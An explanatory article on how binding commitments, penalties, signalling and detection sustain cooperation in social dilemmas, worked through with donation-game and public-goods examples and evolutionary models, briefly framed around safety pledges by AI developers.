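# Why commitments to cooperate resolve social dilemmas, and what follows for pledges by AI developers

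## What is a social dilemma, and what is a commitment?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, although all are better off if all cooperate. Fishing fleets that share a stock of fish face one, and so do countries that would all gain from lower emissions but would each rather let the others make the cuts. A free-rider is anyone who benefits from others' cooperation without contributing.

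A commitment is a step taken beforehand that removes an option or attaches a penalty to using it later. A tenant who has paid a deposit, for example, has an added reason to look after the flat. Theorists first studied commitment in bargaining and nuclear strategy in the 1950s, then in the evolution of cooperation, and recently in artificial intelligence (AI). *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) points out that firms racing for the lead in some field of AI may skip safety checks to get there sooner. Whether a pledge to act safely would change their conduct depends on how making it affects their incentives, and two small games are enough to work that out.

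### The donation game and the public goods game

In the donation game, two players each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to help the other. Helping takes 1 from the helper and gives the partner 4. If both help, each ends with 3, and if neither does, each ends with 0. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the partner gains 4.

| A player's own payoff | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
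|---|---|---|
| Player helps | 3 | −1 |
| Player does not help | 4 | 0 |

If the partner helps, a player gets 4 by refusing and 3 by helping; if the partner refuses, the player gets 0 by refusing and −1 by helping. Refusing is better by 1 in both cases, because helping takes 1 from the player and only the partner's choice determines whether the player receives the 4. The partner can reason in the same way, so both refuse and get 0, when they could have had 3 each. Even a player who knew for certain that the partner was about to help would do better by refusing, so better information would not solve the problem.

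The donation game is a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-person social dilemma. It remains a prisoner's dilemma for any cost of helping, as long as the benefit to the partner is larger. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) used the donation game to work out when prior agreements are advantageous.

Many real dilemmas involve more than two parties, and the usual model for these is the public goods game. Suppose each of five players can put 1 into a pot. The pot then triples, and all five share it equally, including anyone who put in nothing.

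| Number who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | – | 10 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

If all five players contribute, the pot grows from 5 to 15 and each player takes 3, a net gain of 2. If one player contributes nothing, the pot grows from 4 to 12 and each player takes 2.4. The free-rider keeps all of that, while each of the four contributors has a net gain of 1.4 after subtracting their contribution. Compared with full contribution, the free-rider ends up with 0.4 more and each of the other four with 0.6 less.

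Contributing loses a player 0.4 in every row, whatever the others do, because a contribution of 1 becomes 3 and the contributor gets back only a fifth of that, or 0.6. The group as a whole gains 2 from the same contribution. This game is a social dilemma whenever the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players, which here is 5. Below 1, contributing would reduce the group's total, and above 5, the contributor would get back more than they put in. A larger group makes the dilemma worse, because with ten players and the same multiplier, the contributor would get back only 0.3 of each 1.

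Researchers have found several ways to sustain cooperation in social dilemmas. Players who meet repeatedly, or whose reputation follows them to the next partner, can earn future help by helping now. Players who can punish free-riders afterwards can leave them worse off than if they had cooperated. But strangers who meet only once can't rely on repetition and may not be able to rely on reputation, and punishers usually have to give something up to punish. A commitment can work even then, because the parties change the incentives before anyone acts. Han and colleagues left repetition and reputation out of their model to see what agreements could do alone.

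### How a worse option can leave a party better off

A person can gain by having fewer or worse options, odd as that seems. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained this in *An Essay on Bargaining* with the sale of a house. A buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party: if he pays more than $16,000 for the house, he forfeits $5,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see that the buyer will not go above $16,000, and accepts that price if it is better than not selling.

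The buyer never pays the forfeit. The bet works by changing what the seller expects, so the seller has to know about it; a secret bet would only limit the buyer's own options. The bet also has to be hard to undo. Schelling notes that the seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, and then the haggling would start again.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, which grew out of this work, described commitment in general terms as visibly and irreversibly reducing some of one's own payoffs so that others expect different conduct and adjust their own. The philosopher Khan (2025), in *A commitment account of norm externalisation*, likewise defines a commitment as a signal before play that raises both the sender's relative payoff from a certain act and the other party's expectation of that act. On this definition, a private vow is not a commitment to anyone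 else, however sincere.

A commitment, as defined here, need not do good. The house buyer's bet moves money from the seller to him without creating any value. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* makes the general point that commitment serves the common good in some games but in others wins one side a larger share of a fixed total, and that commitments that do harm overall can also evolve. Social dilemmas are a favourable case because all the players can gain from cooperating, as in the donation game, where each gets 3 instead of 0.

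### Bare promises, penalties and closed options

Suppose both players in the donation game promise to help, and nothing happens to a player who breaks the promise. The payoffs stay the same. Refusing still yields 4 rather than 3 if the partner helps, and 0 rather than −1 if the partner refuses. A player who cares only about these payoffs will therefore promise and then refuse, and will expect the partner to do the same. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk, because neither making nor breaking them affects the payoffs. Schelling contrasted talk with moves, in which a player changes the game by visibly accepting a loss or risk, or by narrowing their own later choices. Words alone give a player no incentive to help, though people do believe some promises for reasons that these payoffs leave out.

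Now attach a penalty, written δ (delta), which a player loses by promising and then refusing. Refusing pays 4 − δ if the partner helps and −δ if the partner does not. Helping is better in both cases as soon as δ is greater than 1, the amount a player saves by refusing. With a penalty of 2 the table becomes:

| Payoff to a player who has promised | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
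| Player keeps the promise | 3 | −1 |
| Player breaks the promise | 2 | −2 |

With a penalty of 0.5, refusing would still yield more than cooperating, 3.5 compared with 3. Schelling was clear that too small a penalty leaves the party that takes it on worse off, because it changes nobody's expectations. The threshold is lower in the five-player game, where any penalty above 0.4 makes contributing the better choice.

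A player is deterred only by the penalty he expects. Han and colleagues note that if cheats sometimes escape punishment, the effective penalty shrinks in proportion, so a fine of 2 that is imposed four times in ten is equivalent to a fine of 0.8 and no longer deters. Enforcement needs an authority able to punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due, and Schelling observed that either may be missing. A voter in a secret ballot cannot make a convincing promise to sell his vote, because nobody can check how he voted. Schelling also pointed out that companies benefit from the legal "right" to be sued, because without it nobody could safely lend to them or sign a contract with them.

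The remaining possibility is to remove the option to defect. In one of Schelling's examples, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless for that purpose. In his other example, a man has a bear by the tail. Both would be better off if he let go and the bear left him alone, but the bear would first have to bind itself, either by accepting a penalty or by pulling out its own teeth and claws. Pulling them out requires no court and no judgement about how large a fine should be. But few dilemmas have an option that is so easy to remove, and a party that has removed one cannot restore it if circumstances change. Most agreements therefore rely on penalties.

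A commitment by one side alone does not solve the donation game when both players choose at once. If one player is certain to help, the partner still gets 4 by refusing and only 3 by helping, so the partner refuses and the committed player ends with −1. Schelling found the same in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, where only a pair of promises works if choices are simultaneous. One enforceable promise can be enough when one player chooses first. Suppose the second player promises, under a penalty of 2, to return any help received. If the first player helps, the second gets 3 by helping back and only 2 by refusing, so the first player can expect 3 from helping and 0 from holding back. The promise also raises the second player's own payoff from 0 to 3, because the penalty makes its previously best outcome, receiving help without returning it, worse than helping back.

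### How strategies spread by imitation

The discussion so far has assumed that players calculate what to do. Much of the work on commitment drops that assumption and uses evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in 1973 to explain contests between animals. A payoff in the biological version represents reproductive success. Most models of agreements use a social version, in which the payoff represents how attractive a strategy looks to others.

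A population of players, often 100, meet one another and collect payoffs. One player then compares its average payoff with that of another, the model, and may copy the model's strategy. The probability of copying is 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the model's lead in payoff and β (beta) sets how closely imitation follows success. At β = 0, the player copies half the time, whatever the payoffs. At β = 0.1, a value that Han and colleagues used, a player copies a model who is ahead by 1 about 52.5 per cent of the time and a model who is behind by 1 about 47.5 per cent of the time. Because imitation is this noisy, a small payoff advantage takes many rounds to have a large effect.

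Imitation alone cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses, so the modellers also let players occasionally switch to a strategy at random. If these switches are rare enough, each new strategy either takes over the population or disappears before the next one arrives. The population then spends nearly all its time with everyone using the same strategy, and the modellers estimate the share of that time spent on each one.

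In the donation game with a population of 100, free-riders earn about 1.04 more than helpers, whatever the mix of the two. At β = 0.1, a single free-rider among 99 helpers takes over the population about one time in ten, while a single helper among 99 free-riders does so about one time in 300,000. Cooperation collapses without anyone having to be cynical or clever, and the average payoff falls from 3 to 0.

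For large populations, a shortcut is to test for risk dominance. Strategy A risk-dominates strategy B if A's payoffs against A and against B add up to more than B's payoffs against A and against B. This means A does better on average when a player is equally likely to meet either strategy. A lone A-player is then more likely to take over a population of B-players than the reverse. In the donation game, helping scores 3 − 1 = 2 and refusing scores 4 + 0 = 4, so refusing risk-dominates helping.

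The test is most useful when neither strategy is always better. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives a game in which two friendly players get 50 each, two aggressive players get 20 each, and an aggressive player who meets a friendly one gets 40 while the friendly one gets 0. Each strategy is the best reply to itself. Adding each strategy's payoffs against the two types of opponent gives 50 + 0 = 50 for friendliness and 40 + 20 = 60 for aggression. Aggression is therefore risk-dominant, although everyone would be better off if all were friendly. A strategy can lose when strategies spread by imitation, even if it is best for everyone and stable once everyone has adopted it.

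*Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) gives the version for groups, which adds up each strategy's payoffs over every possible mix of strategies in the group. In the five-player public goods game, a contributor's payoffs sum to 4 across groups with one to five contributors, while a free-rider's payoffs sum to 6 across groups with zero to four contributors.

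Penalties reverse these results. If every player in the donation game has promised to help and the penalty for a breach is 2, helping scores 2 and refusing scores 2 − 2 = 0, so helpers spread. But this example assumes that everyone has promised, and that drawing up and policing the promises doesn't reduce anyone's payoff. If players can refuse to promise, promise in bad faith, or leave the burden of arranging agreements to others, each of these is a separate strategy, and cooperation has to pass the test against each one.

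## How does a prior agreement keep free-riders out?

A prior agreement deprives free-riders who refuse to sign of the partner they hoped to exploit, and it penalizes those who sign in bad faith. Han and colleagues modeled both effects in a two-player game and worked out how low the cost of an agreement must be, and how high its penalty, for cooperation to spread.

### The agreement game

The game adds a step to the donation game, in which helping costs a player 1 and gives the partner 4. Before either player acts, one of them can propose that both promise to help. The proposer pays the set-up cost, written ε (epsilon), which stands for the effort of drafting the agreement and making it enforceable. What follows depends on the partner:

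- A partner who accepts and helps gets 3, and the proposer gets 3 − ε.
- A partner who accepts and then refuses to help pays the penalty δ, which the proposer receives as compensation.
- If the partner turns the proposal down, the proposer declines to play. Both get 0, and the proposer saves the set-up cost.

Proposers compete with four other strategies. Unconditional cooperators always help and will sign any agreement but never propose one. Honest non-signers never help and turn down every proposal. False signers accept and then refuse to help. Second-order free-riders help only if someone else has proposed an agreement and paid for it. Han and colleagues left out the other possible strategies because one of these five always does at least as well. For example, Ogbo and colleagues point out that in a similar game, a player who proposes an agreement and then cheats would do better not to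 propose.

With a set-up cost of 0.4 and a penalty of 2, each row below gives one strategy's payoff against each of the five strategies it can meet.

| | Proposer | Unconditional cooperator | Honest non-signer | False signer | Second-order free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Honest non-signer | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
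| False signer | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second-order free-rider | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two proposers average 2.8 each because only one of them loses the 0.4 needed to set up the agreement, and each does so half the time. A proposer who meets a false signer loses 1 by helping and 0.4 on the set-up, then collects 2, for a net gain of 0.6.

Honest non-signers get 4 from an unconditional cooperator but nothing from a proposer, who won't play with them. The size of the fine, δ, doesn't affect them because they never pay it. False signers do get to play and receive the proposer's help, so only the fine makes signing falsely unprofitable.

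### How cheap and how strict an agreement must be

The risk-dominance test compares two strategies by adding up what each earns against itself and against the other. In this example, the benefit of being helped, b, is 4 and the cost of helping, c, is 1. Against honest non-signers, proposers total b − c − ε/2 and the non-signers total 0. Proposers therefore have the higher total if ε is below 2(b − c), which is 6 in this example, whatever the size of the penalty.

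Second-order free-riders are harder to beat:

- Proposers total (b − c − ε/2) + (b − c − ε).
- Second-order free-riders total (b − c) + 0.

Proposers do better if b − c is more than 3ε/2, that is, if ε is below 2(b − c)/3, which is 2 in the example. Any ε below this limit also meets the condition for doing better than honest non-signers.

Against false signers the penalty matters:

- Proposers total (b − c − ε/2) + (δ − c − ε).
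- False signers total (b − δ) + 0.

The b cancels, leaving 2δ > 2c + 3ε/2, or δ > c + 3ε/4. Han and colleagues give this condition, together with ε < 2(b − c)/3, for proposers to risk-dominate all three uncooperative strategies. With c = 1 and ε = 0.4, the penalty δ must exceed 1.3.

| | δ = 2 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer against proposer | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Proposer against false signer | 0.6 | −0.4 |
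| **Proposer's total** | **3.4** | **2.4** |
| False signer against proposer | 2 | 3 |
| False signer against false signer | 0 | 0 |
| **False signer's total** | **2** | **3** |

Agreements spread when the penalty is 2, but when it is 1, false signers take over because they earn 3 from every proposer they meet, more than proposers earn from each other. A proposer who cannot always collect the penalty of 2 must collect it at least 65 per cent of the time to keep the average penalty above the threshold.

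When both players had already promised at no cost, any penalty above 1 was enough. Here the threshold is 0.3 higher because proposers also have to earn back what they spend on agreements. They pay half of ε on average when they meet each other and all of it when they meet a false signer, which averages to three-quarters of ε.

The size of the penalty needed also depends on who receives it. The 2 in front of δ is there because the same payment makes the false signer poorer and the proposer richer. If the money went to a court instead, the proposer would not be compensated for the loss, and the penalty would have to exceed 2.6 rather than 1.3 to pass the test.

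### Who pays for the agreement

Second-order free-riders get 3 from a proposer, because setting up the agreement reduces only the proposer's payoff, while two proposers get only 2.8 each. Second-order free-riders therefore do slightly better than everyone else in a population made up almost entirely of proposers. No penalty for breaking an agreement can change this, because they keep every agreement they sign.

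Second-order free-riders do badly with each other, though. When two of them meet, each waits for a proposal that never comes, so neither helps and both get 0. A proposer who meets one gets 2.6. In a population of 100, proposers earn more than second-order free-riders once nine members are second-order free-riders, so the strategy can start to spread but rarely takes over.

Unconditional cooperators are a bigger threat to proposers. They also avoid the set-up cost, and they get 3 from each other as well as from proposers, so nothing stops them from spreading. With imitation as noisy as before (β = 0.1), a lone unconditional cooperator takes over a population of 99 proposers about one time in 37. Everyone then helps without an agreement, so any of the three uncooperative strategies can invade and get 4 from each encounter.

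Cooperation then stays low until a new proposer appears. Proposers lose nothing to honest non-signers and gain once there are two proposers, so a lone proposer has about a one in 25 chance of taking over a population of honest non-signers. The chance is about one in 17 against false signers, at a penalty of 2, and more than one in five against second-order free-riders. Each of these three strategies has less than a one in 10,000 chance of displacing proposers directly. The population therefore cycles from proposers to unconditional cooperators to one of the uncooperative strategies and back to proposers. Proposers predominate most of the time because they take long to displace and soon return.

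The next table shows the share of time that a population of 100 spends with each strategy. The first two columns follow from the payoffs in the example. The third, from Han (2016), *Emergence of Social Punishment and Cooperation through Prior Commitments*, has a costlier agreement and a heavier penalty.

| | ε = 0.4, δ = 1 | ε = 0.4, δ = 2 | ε = 1, δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers | 26% | 68% | 53% |
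| Unconditional cooperators | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Honest non-signers | 13% | 12% | 20% |
| False signers | 55% | 10% | 10% |
| Second-order free-riders | 4% | 3% | 7% |

Players help each other about three-quarters of the time in the middle column, but almost never in the donation game without agreements. Even when an agreement comfortably meets both conditions, the population is uncooperative for the other quarter of the time. The third column has a larger penalty than the second but less cooperation, because the set-up cost is higher. Han and colleagues found the same pattern across a wide range of values. Raising the penalty above its threshold adds very little cooperation, and the level of cooperation depends on the set-up cost. Once ε passes its limit, second-order free-riders become the most common strategy, followed by honest non-signers.

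One remedy, which Han and colleagues added to the model, is for proposers to play only with partners who pay half the cost of the agreement. A second-order free-rider who pays half now gets 2.8 from a proposer, the same as proposers get from each other, and one who refuses gets nothing. The conditions relax to ε below 2(b − c) and δ above c + ε/4. In the example, ε must now be below 6 instead of 2, and δ above 1.1 instead of 1.3. Proposers who insist on sharing do slightly worse than generous ones only when agreements cost almost nothing, because the demand deters some partners.

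Another option is to make one agreement cover many rounds. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* extends the model to players who meet repeatedly, and finds that a high set-up cost does less harm there because it is spread over those rounds. In the example, a cost of 5 would be far too much for one round, but over ten rounds it comes to 0.5 a round.

### Agreement compared with punishment

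Without an agreement, players can still punish those who fail to help. In the standard model of costly punishment, the punisher helps, sees that the partner did not, and pays ε to make the partner lose δ, but receives no compensation. *A synergy of costly punishment and commitment in cooperation dilemmas* (Han and Lenaerts, 2016) shows that punishers pass the same risk-dominance test only if δ exceeds 2c + ε, which is 2.4 in the example, compared with 1.3 for an agreement.

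Most of this advantage comes from the compensation. If the fines went to a court instead of the injured player, the agreement would need a penalty of 2.6, slightly more than punishment needs. Prior consent also helps by letting proposers avoid honest non-signers, whereas a punisher has to meet them, lose 1 and then lose more by punishing them.

The gap was much wider in simulations. Han and colleagues used a harsher game, in which helping costs 1 and gives the partner only 2, and set ε at about 0.05. Punishers needed a δ of around 14 to reach the level of cooperation that agreements achieved with far smaller penalties. A heavier fine keeps helping punishers long after it has stopped making a difference to proposers. One reason for the gap is that punishers and unconditional cooperators earn exactly the same when nobody misbehaves, so unconditional cooperators can replace punishers by chance,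 which leaves no one to stop defectors.

Punishment does better where agreements are expensive. Second-order free-riders break no agreement, so a proposer has no claim against them, but a punisher can fine them for refusing to help when nobody proposes one. Han and Lenaerts tried a strategy that proposes an agreement with probability q and otherwise relies on punishment. They tested it in the harsher game with a set-up cost of 0.75, just above the two-thirds at which agreements alone start losing to second-order free-riders. For a wide range of q, the mixture was more common than either pure strategy. More frequent proposals limited false signers, and more frequent punishment limited second-order free-riders. At some settings the mixture was more than twice as common as the better pure strategy, and the gain was largest where the set-up cost was high.

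A refundable deposit ties agreement and punishment together more tightly. Players leave a deposit with a neutral institution before the game and get it back only if they help and also punish those who don't help or didn't sign. They pay for punishment only when there is someone to punish, whereas a standing enforcement fund costs its members money every round. Enforcement is again the weak point. As long as everyone behaves, signers who would never punish anyone still get their deposits back, so they can multiply unnoticed until no one is left to enforce the rule. The scheme also fines people who never signed, which removes some of the appeal of an agreement.

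### When defectors punish cooperators

The models of punishment so far assume that only cooperators punish. In experiments in many countries, some people who contributed little also paid to punish those who had contributed more. Researchers call this antisocial punishment.

With the values that Han used, punishing takes 1 from the punisher and a fine of 3 from the player punished. A cooperative punisher who meets an antisocial one loses 1 by helping, 1 by punishing and 3 through the other's fine, and ends with −5. The antisocial punisher gains 4 from the help, loses 1 by punishing and 3 through the fine, and ends with 0. Two cooperative punishers get 3 each, and two antisocial ones get 0 each. Adding each strategy's payoffs against both types gives −2 for cooperative punishment and 0 for antisocial punishment, so antisocial punishment risk-dominates. Raising the fine doesn't help, because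 both types impose it and both totals fall equally.

Letting people opt out doesn't help much either. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reviews models of a public goods game that players may sit out, and reports that antisocial punishment returns cooperation to about its level without any punishment. However, antisocial punishers have their own free-rider problem, because defectors who leave the punishing to others avoid its cost. According to *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017), this can make ordinary punishment work again.

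Agreements offer a more direct answer, because only those who sign and then cheat owe a penalty. A cooperator who has kept the agreement owes nothing, and a defector who turned it down never gets to play against a proposer. Han compared three populations with the same costs and fines:

| | Cooperation at the values above | Average over 10,000 random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment only | 1% | 8% |
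| Agreements only | 63% | 41% |
| Both | 81% | 65% |

Cooperative punishers, who barely existed when punishment was the only option, made up 66 per cent of the third population, and proposers only 12 per cent. Proposers first displace the antisocial punishers, who cannot harm them. Cooperative punishers then displace most of the proposers, and agreements become rare. They have the advantage because they accept agreements without giving up any payoff to arrange them, and they cooperate with each other without that loss. Unlike unconditional cooperators, they can also defend themselves once the proposers have gone.

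Agreements worked less reliably across the random settings than the single example suggests. With agreements alone, cooperation passed 50 per cent in only 45 per cent of the settings, and with both options it did so in 75 per cent. Many of the settings failed one of the conditions derived above, since Han drew set-up costs of up to 3 and benefits as low as 2. Han also assumed that once an agreement exists, nobody punishes outside its terms. If a false signer could retaliate against the proposer who claimed compensation, part of the old problem would return.

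### Predicting what a partner will do

People often cooperate without a contract, and asking a close friend for one can even cause offence. If a player can tell that a partner will help, the set-up cost is wasted. In *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, Han, Santos and colleagues (2015) modelled players who first try to predict their partner's intention. If they are confident enough in the prediction, they act on it, helping an expected helper and refusing to help an expected defector. Otherwise, they propose an agreement as before.

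The model draws confidence uniformly between 0 and 1 and makes accuracy proportional to it. In the simplest case, a prediction held with confidence 0.8 is right 80 per cent of the time. A player who trusts only predictions above 0.6 will then propose agreements in 60 per cent of encounters and rely on its prediction in the other 40 per cent, where it will be right four times in five. A lower threshold means fewer agreements but lets more free-riders through, while a higher one wastes agreements on partners who would have helped anyway.

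An intermediate threshold for trusting predictions worked best. Prediction improved most on always proposing an agreement when either of the two conditions failed, because agreements cost a lot or the penalty was too small. Players also did better by trusting predictions more readily when cooperation was worth more or the predictions were more accurate. But if accuracy was low relative to confidence, second-order free-riders took over. The result therefore depends on players knowing roughly how good their own judgement is, which is hard when they are judging strangers.

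### The freedom to decline

All these results for agreements assume that a proposer can decline to interact with someone who refuses to sign. This is a mild assumption in a two-player donation game, because a proposer who has to interact can still refuse to help, and both players then get 0, as they would if they had not interacted.

If the proposer has to help regardless, the first of the two effects disappears. An honest non-signer then gets 4 from a proposer, and the proposer gets −1. Proposers total 2.8 − 1 = 1.8 on the risk-dominance test and honest non-signers total 4, so refusing to sign spreads. A larger penalty does not change this, because it applies only to those who signed. Groups that produce something everyone shares often face this problem, since they cannot withhold it from one member without withholding it from all.

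Players must also lose the freedom to opt out once they sign. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, Song and Han (2025) let players sign an agreement and then leave without penalty, for a safe payoff between that of mutual defection and that of mutual cooperation. Players who signed and then defected weren't punished either. Being able to leave made players somewhat more willing to sign, but most of them then left, and cooperation fell to near zero as soon as signing had any cost.

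Song and Han then introduced rewards for keeping the agreement. When only signers who cooperated received one, a reward of about 0.75 was enough to make cooperation widespread, in a game where mutual cooperation had a payoff of 1. When signers who left could claim it too, some signed, collected the reward and left. But where leaving had a high payoff and the budget for rewards was small, this looser rule could make the population as a whole better off, because people were free to leave when it was worthwhile.

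## What makes a pledge a signal worth believing?

In the agreement game, all players know the size of the penalty, and everyone who cheats incurs it. Outside the model, a party usually hears a promise first and then has to work out whether anything would make the speaker keep it. Sometimes the promise alone is credible, provided the speaker has no reason to lie.

### When talk is enough

Cheap talk works well between parties who want the same thing. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together in a town with several good restaurants. Each gets 3 if they pick the same good one and 0 if they pick different ones. When Susan says where she is going, Roberto has two reasons to believe her, which Farrell and Rabin call self-signaling and self-committing. Her message is self-signaling because she would want him to believe it only if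 it were true, and self-committing because going there is her best choice once he believes it.

A promise to help in the donation game passes neither test. A player gains 4 from her partner's help whatever she plans to do herself, so she has as much reason to promise if she intends to refuse as if she intends to help, and her partner learns nothing from the promise. Being believed doesn't change her incentives either, because she still gets 1 more by refusing.

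The stag hunt lies in between. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter 8. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because if the other hunter believes it and hunts stag, keeping the promise yields 9 and breaking it yields 8. But it is not self-signaling, because a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, which raises his own payoff from 7 to 8. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise is not credible. Farrell and Rabin found his argument forceful but suspected that talking would still help the hunters a good deal. So it matters whether parties who say they would cooperate if others did would actually prefer to, or would free-ride given the chance.

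### Handshakes and mimics

In an evolving population, even a costless signal can support cooperation for a while. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, the economist Arthur Robson (1990) imagined mutants who recognize each other by a sign, which he called the secret handshake. In the donation game, handshakers who help only each other get 3 from their own kind and 0 from everyone else, while the free-riders around them always get 0, so the handshakers spread.

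Then a mimic appears who gives the sign and refuses to help. It gets 4 from every handshaker, 1 more than handshakers get from one another, so the donation game's original problem returns, with the mimics as free-riders. Robson concluded that a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can reach the better outcome only temporarily. Wiseman and Yilankaya, in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, also had a second wave of mutants imitate the handshake, but they showed that cooperation still occurs for a positive fraction of the time, even as mutations become extremely rare.

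Making a signal costly does not by itself keep exploiters from copying it, because they may be able to send it as easily as cooperators can. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) reports simulations of 1,800 agents with 100 possible signals. Each signal reduced the sender's payoff by a fixed amount, which was the same for exploiters and cooperators, so the cost did not separate the two. Signals that led others to cooperate spread, attracted exploiters and lost their effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survived but defection was more frequent, and in the most common type of encounter one agent cooperated while the other defected. In the stag hunt, almost all agents ended up cooperating.

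### Costs that fall on the dishonest

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows that a signal can distinguish two groups when it costs one group less than the other. Suppose an employer cannot see which applicants are able. Able workers are worth 2 to the employer and the others 1. A unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and the others 1, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. An able worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than 1. A less able worker would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than 1. So only able workers get the education, and the employer is right to treat it as a sign of ability. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

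Able workers in this example still spend 0.75 to prove their ability. A binding pledge can do better, because a signer who breaks it pays a penalty of δ and one who keeps it pays nothing. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* reaches a similar conclusion about animals. Signals that put little burden on the sender can stay honest as long as faking them would do the faker enough harm.

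In the donation game, a payment in advance would work much less well than a penalty for breaking a promise. *Cooperating to show that you care* models people who give a costly gift to show they can be trusted. To deter a cheat who is indifferent to the other person, the gift must cost more than he would gain by abusing the trust it wins. In the donation game that gain is 4, but an honest player gains only 3 from mutual help. A gift large enough to deter cheats would therefore deter honest players too, unless they cared about the partner for other reasons. A penalty of 4.5 for breaking a promise would deter cheats and cost honest players nothing.

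A much smaller penalty is enough to change what most signers do. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) distinguishes the binding effect of a commitment from its signalling effect, which is to reveal what sort of party made it. With a penalty of 2, an ordinary player who signs will help, and the partner can rely on this without knowing anything about the player's character. But a player for whom helping costs 3 would sign, refuse to help and end with 4 − 2 = 2, compared with 0 for openly declining. Only a penalty above 4 makes declining the better choice for everyone who does not mean to help. Below that level, the partner still has to consider whether the signer has an unusual reason to cheat.

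### The chance of detection

These penalties are based on the assumption that others detect every breach. Suppose instead that a player gains 1 by breaking a pledge and that others detect the breach with probability q. The expected penalty is then qδ, so a player who weighs only payoffs will keep the pledge if qδ > 1, or δ > 1/q. The penalty must exceed 2 if others detect half of all breaches, and 10 if they detect only one in ten.

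The 1/q condition applies to one signer choosing between keeping and breaking a promise, not to whether cooperation spreads through a population. In Han and colleagues' model, false signers always cheat, and they spread if others see them doing well. For proposers to risk-dominate them, the expected penalty has to exceed 1.3, the threshold derived earlier for a set-up cost of 0.4.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a calculating signer | Penalty needed for proposers to risk-dominate false signers |
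|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 | 1.3 |
| One in two | 2 | 2.6 |
| One in ten | 10 | 13 |

If cheating were certain to be detected and the penalty were 1.2, a signer who weighed the payoffs would keep the promise. But false signers would total 2.8 on the risk-dominance test and proposers only 2.6, so cheating would still tend to spread by imitation. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* makes the related point that proving an honest equilibrium exists in a signalling model does not show that a population will reach it, because the population may settle into a partly dishonest one.

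Raising the penalty can make up for poor detection only up to a point. A contractor without assets cannot pay damages, however large the sum in the contract. Schelling also observed that a threat may not be believable if carrying it out would hurt the punisher too much. A government that threatens to end all aid to an ally over a misuse of funds may not convince anyone, but a threat to cut aid slightly for each small misuse is easier to believe.

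Another limit, which Raub found, is that a hostage must not be too valuable if an honest party can lose it through bad luck. In the donation game, suppose that a court fines 50 per cent of cheats and, by mistake, 5 per cent of honest signers. A fine of 2.3 would deter cheating, and honest signers would lose about 0.12 on average. But if the court fines 10 per cent of cheats and 8 per cent of honest signers, the fine must exceed 50 to deter cheating, and honest signers would lose more than 4 on average. Since they gain only 3 from cooperating, they would be better off not signing.

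Better detection avoids both problems. Schelling suggested that when people cannot observe the conduct that matters, they write the agreement in terms of something they can observe. An employer who cannot watch a salesman's effort can pay a commission on sales, and one who cannot catch thieves can treat a certain loss of stock as evidence of theft. These measures are easier to check, but they also punish people for things outside their control.

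### Where the penalty comes from

A party can back its pledge with a deposit or "hostage", something valuable that it hands over in advance and loses if it cheats. Raub shows that this binds the party if the hostage is worth more to it than the gain from cheating. Schelling's extreme example is a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner could confess a crime of his own to the kidnapper, who could reveal it if the prisoner reported him.

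The holder of a hostage may keep it even if the other party honors the agreement. An employee who buys a house near a new job avoids this risk because the employer cannot take the house, but the house would not compensate the employer if the employee left. A contract to repay training costs would provide compensation. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) describes such commitments as reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship. When both sides post a hostage, each has some protection against the other.

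*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) compares four kinds of cost that might make a threat more believable. One is a payment that a party recovers by doing what it said it would, like a refundable deposit. Quek asked 1,707 American adults how likely a country was to carry out a threat. Only the recoverable payment made the threat more believable even when the cost was low.

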